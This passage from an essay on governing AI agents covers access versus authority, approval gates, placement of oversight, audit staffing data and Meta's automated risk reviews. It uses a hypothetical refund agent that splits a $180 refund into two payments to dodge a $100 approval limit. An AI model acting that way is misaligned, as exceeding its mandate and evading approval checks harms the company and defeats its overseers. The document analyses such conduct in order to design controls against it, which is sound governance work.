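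Companies have long had to answer for people who act on their behalf, so they already have controls they can adapt for agents. The most useful idea in the argument is the distinction between access and authority. A shop assistant with a key to the stockroom has access to the goods but no authority to take them home. The refund agent's access let it pay $180 in two parts, but its mandate gave it no authority to do so. A shop assistant usually understands the difference without being told. For agents, Chandrasekhar and colleagues would back up written instructions with permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logs.

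They would also test agents with significant authority, under realistic and hostile conditions, to see whether each agent keeps to its restrictions, protects sensitive data, waits for approval and resists attempts to widen its authority. When an agent exceeds its authority, the company could restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it or retire it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues accept that no set of controls will prevent all misconduct, but good controls also help a company show afterwards that it governed the agent responsibly. Their firm advises companies on such matters and so gains if clients adopt the framework, but the legal reasoning doesn't depend on that.

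Some of these controls need little adaptation. In 2024, Debevoise recommended a "maker-checker" process, in which one person makes a change and another has to approve it, to guard against employees tampering with AI systems. An approval gate works the same way when an agent's refunds above $100 need someone else's approval. *Agentic AI Governance*, by the consultancy Bain, similarly recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and job description, like an employee.

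The comparison with employees becomes less helpful because a company can copy an agent. If one clerk misreads the returns policy, the other clerks will probably still apply it correctly. If the retailer runs 20 copies of an agent, all 20 may misread it. For the same reason, maker-checker loses much of its value when a copy of the agent does the checking. A manager who suspends one agent also has to know whether another copy is working under a different account.

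An auditor can copy an AI agent and rerun a case 25 times with the same records, which wouldn't be possible with a clerk, who would remember the previous attempts.

A company also can't discipline an agent. A clerk who hears that a colleague was fired for splitting refunds has a good reason not to try it, but the refund agent has no salary or career to lose, and retiring it does not deter its replacement. The corrective measures on the lawyers' list therefore have to work by removing the cause of the problem or the access that allowed it. Controls on an agent have to prevent more than controls on an employee do, because the company can't rely on fear of the consequences.

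Employees also report one another. Ten clerks at a refund desk might notice that a manager is approving refunds for her friends, and one of them might tell the auditors. If an agent replaces the clerks, the retailer loses those potential witnesses unless it builds a substitute.

Calling an AI agent an "employee" can make managers worse at catching its errors. According to the abstract of Wiles's experiment, managers caught 16% fewer errors when the same draft came from an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool, and asked for additional review 44% more often. Both results apply only to managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers were about 23% of the participants, and that the label made little difference to the others. Ferrazzi and Smith's figure of 18% fewer errors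 caught comes from the same experiment.

The restriction makes the finding less certain. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports a total of more than 1,200 managers and executives. If about 23% of them worked at organisations that put agents on their charts, and they were split evenly among the experiment's three versions (an AI tool, an AI employee and a human employee), each version had only around 90. These organisations may also differ from others in ways that affect how carefully managers check. Still, 31% of the leaders said their companies already presented AI as a teammate or employee, so the possible harm isn't confined to a few unusual firms.

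PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* recommends treating agents as workforce counterparts "without treating them as employees". The retailer could follow this by using the employee controls that work, such as a defined role and limited permissions, and listing the refund manager on the chart instead of the agent.

### Where to place the oversight

Companies can assign oversight of agents to the departments that use them, to compliance, to a central AI office, or to several functions at once. The split refund shows how these arrangements differ.

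| Who oversees agents | Main advantage | Main weakness | What happens after the split refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business unit | Its staff know which claims are plausible and can act at once | Departments set different standards and want to save money | The manager fixes her agent, but the purchasing department, whose agent has the same flaw, never hears about it |
| Compliance | It is further from cost and sales targets | It can't independently challenge limits that it sets itself | Compliance has to decide whether its own limit was badly written |
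| A central AI office | It sees every agent and can set common technical limits | It knows less about the work and may also build the agents | It finds the flaw in every agent that makes payments, but can't tell which of the 34 claims were valid |
| Several functions | Each decision goes to people who understand it | Two functions may do the same task and another task may have no owner | Everyone does their part, and nobody searches for earlier cases |

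Legal advice tends to favour sharing oversight of agents among several functions. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, from a law firm, notes that an agent may affect a company's existing obligations on cybersecurity, privacy, record-keeping and outside suppliers. No one department is likely to know all four subjects well. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes one way to divide the work, in which product teams test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity and privacy teams fit it into their own procedures and incident plans, and frontline staff who use its output report problems. At the retailer, a clerk who notices two $90 payments on one order would be one of these frontline staff and would need to know whom to tell.

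Someone still has to settle disagreements. Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025) recommends naming one senior owner when several executives share a major AI project. This would reduce the gaps, and the owner would not need to understand every function's work.

KPMG and The Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore want companies to route all AI systems through a central hub, but they accept centralised, federated or hybrid arrangements, depending on how much risk the company is willing to take. The timing of review matters as much as the structure. Bain's *How Control Functions Can Enable AI Ambition at Scale* says companies often ask risk and control teams for approval late, which causes delays and defensive behaviour. If compliance first saw the refund agent a week before launch, it could only approve the agent or delay the launch.

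None of these publications compares error rates under different arrangements, so the choice rests on judgement. A retailer with one agent can leave oversight with the refund manager and ask compliance to review her mandate, because a central office would be expensive at that scale. With 50 agents, it would make sense for a central office to keep the inventory and set technical limits while each department supervised its own agents. Internal audit should stay outside both arrangements, because it has to examine how well the chosen one works.

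### Audit and compliance jobs so far

Some audit departments are shrinking, as might happen if monitoring were already replacing auditors. The Internal Audit Foundation asked audit heads how their staff and budgets had changed over the past year.

| Share of internal audit functions that: | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Financial services, 2024 | Financial services, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 11% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
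| Added staff | 25% | 23% | 25% | 32% |
| Had a budget cut | 11% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| Had a budget increase | 34% | 23% | 38% | 40% |

The rise in staff cuts from 11% to 18% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Foundation's report never attributes it to AI. Pugliese (2026), in *What to Learn From the Pulse Data*, discusses the cuts in the context of disruption in markets, policy and business operations. As the IIA's chief executive, he has a reason to prefer explanations that don't make auditors obsolete. But CFO Brew's *Internal auditors had a rough 2025* (2026) also gives the economy as the likely cause, and Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 19% of audit functions cut staff in 2009, long before AI agents could have replaced them.

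The pattern across industries also fits an economic explanation better. The share of audit departments with budget cuts rose most in health care (from 6% to 33%) and education (from 9% to 31%), which both depend heavily on public money. Banks and insurers have automated a great deal of monitoring, yet their audit departments were more likely to grow than to shrink. The share adding staff rose from 25% to 32%, but this increase could be chance because only 97 financial firms answered. The survey closed in early December 2025, so it can't show how agents introduced since then have affected audit jobs.

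No comparable survey of compliance staff appears alongside these figures, and the best-documented case comes from one company, Meta. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate most reviews of the risks in its new products (WYSU, 2025). The documents NPR obtained covered sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, according to Fortune (2025). In October, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In an internal memo, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer, credited "a more consistent and automated process" with more accurate and reliable results.

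Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* doubts that this shows AI replacing compliance staff, because the memo refers to automation, which may mean ordinary software, and because Meta had hired far too many people in the early 2020s. The documents from May weaken the first objection, since they show that Meta intended to use AI for this kind of review, but the second is still a good one. The reported parts of the memo contain no figures to support its claim about accuracy.

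The dismissed staff seem to have worked on Meta's compliance with a 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. That settlement also requires independent audits every other year until 2039. Meta could therefore automate its own reviews and still need outsiders to examine them.

Much of the other evidence is about planned job cuts. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Standard Chartered intends to cut corporate function roles by more than 15% by 2030 as it adopts AI, and that HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs. Neither figure is specific to compliance. The Business Times' *What the furore over ‘lower-value human capital’ reveals about AI* describes Standard Chartered as one of the first large global banks to link planned cuts explicitly to AI. The article also reports that Wall Street lost more than 10,000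 jobs last year, the most since 2016, but these were jobs of every kind, lost for several reasons.

Observed changes in banking are smaller. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI. The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* finds that banks are mostly trying AI in particular functions, including customer service and transaction monitoring. Transaction monitoring is compliance work, so these trials could eventually affect compliance jobs.

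A bank's statements about replacing staff also depend on its audience. Investors like to hear about savings. According to Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers*, regulators are likely to distrust a bank that claims it can replace compliance staff without worse results, so many banks assure them that AI will only help investigators work better. The US examination manual for money-laundering controls calls for suitable resources, which may include adequate staffing, but sets no number. A bank could therefore cut some posts and still meet the standard. Moody's sells compliance tools, and its advice fits its interest in selling them without alarming regulators.

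Companies that overstate what their agents do may get into legal trouble. Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026) warns that investors and regulators can test claims about agents' autonomy or business impact quite easily. Software vendors' claims call for similar caution. Savant Labs' *373 Chief Audit Execs Said They Need More Resources* uses the Internal Audit Foundation's figures on tight budgets to sell automated audit workflows, but the figures don't show that Savant's product would make up for the lack of money.

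### The cases for and against replacement

KPMG and The Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore recommend "real-time monitoring over retrospective auditing" and consider testing samples afterwards poorly suited to agents. Their case is strong for routine comparisons. If a compliance officer at the retailer spends 40 hours a month reading 480 refunds, at five minutes each, and one in a thousand contains an error, she will find about one error every two months. The retailer's monitor checks all 20,000 cases and catches about 18 of the 20 errors, so paying her to keep reading ordinary refunds at random makes little sense.

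Many companies would also have nobody to do this work by hand. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 30% of audit heads said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier. KPMG and The Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore report that auditors in Singapore cover AI and digital disruption less than the severity of the risk would warrant. Without an automated check, these companies may have no check at all, so even a mediocre monitor would be an improvement. Some compliance work may need very few people. An expert at the European Banking Authority told The Business Times that the technology to fully automate customer identity checks already exists, but that banks must keep at least some human oversight.

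This may not save much labour. At the retailer, the refund manager spends about 35 hours a month reviewing the monitor's 418 alerts, so the retailer saves only five of the compliance officer's 40 hours. It finds many more errors, if the manager recognises them, but the work has mostly moved from compliance to the refund desk. If the retailer then cut a compliance post, it could report that AI had replaced the post, even if the manager soon needed an assistant. Headcounts in one department are therefore poor evidence of how much oversight work has disappeared.

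Someone also has to check that the monitoring works. If internal audit ran it, as the Singapore playbook's move from sample testing to real-time monitoring might suggest, the board would have no independent opinion from inside the company on whether it worked. The same problem arises if auditors help design AI systems, as the playbook advises, and choose the controls.

The law firm Jones Walker makes the best argument for keeping manual checks. Because approval becomes a habit, it recommends random samples that bypass the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't predict which cases will be checked closely. It also recommends audits that look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons, and wants staff to see it as normal to stop an agent when something looks slightly wrong.

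A random sample would seldom include errors as rare as the refund agent's, but people who read cases may question a policy that the agent is following correctly. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought the company's reviews could become more efficient, but warned that their quality would suffer if it pushed automation too far. Another former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously. If people were already missing such problems, software trained or instructed to repeat their reviews might miss them too, and Meta would have fewer employees to notice them.
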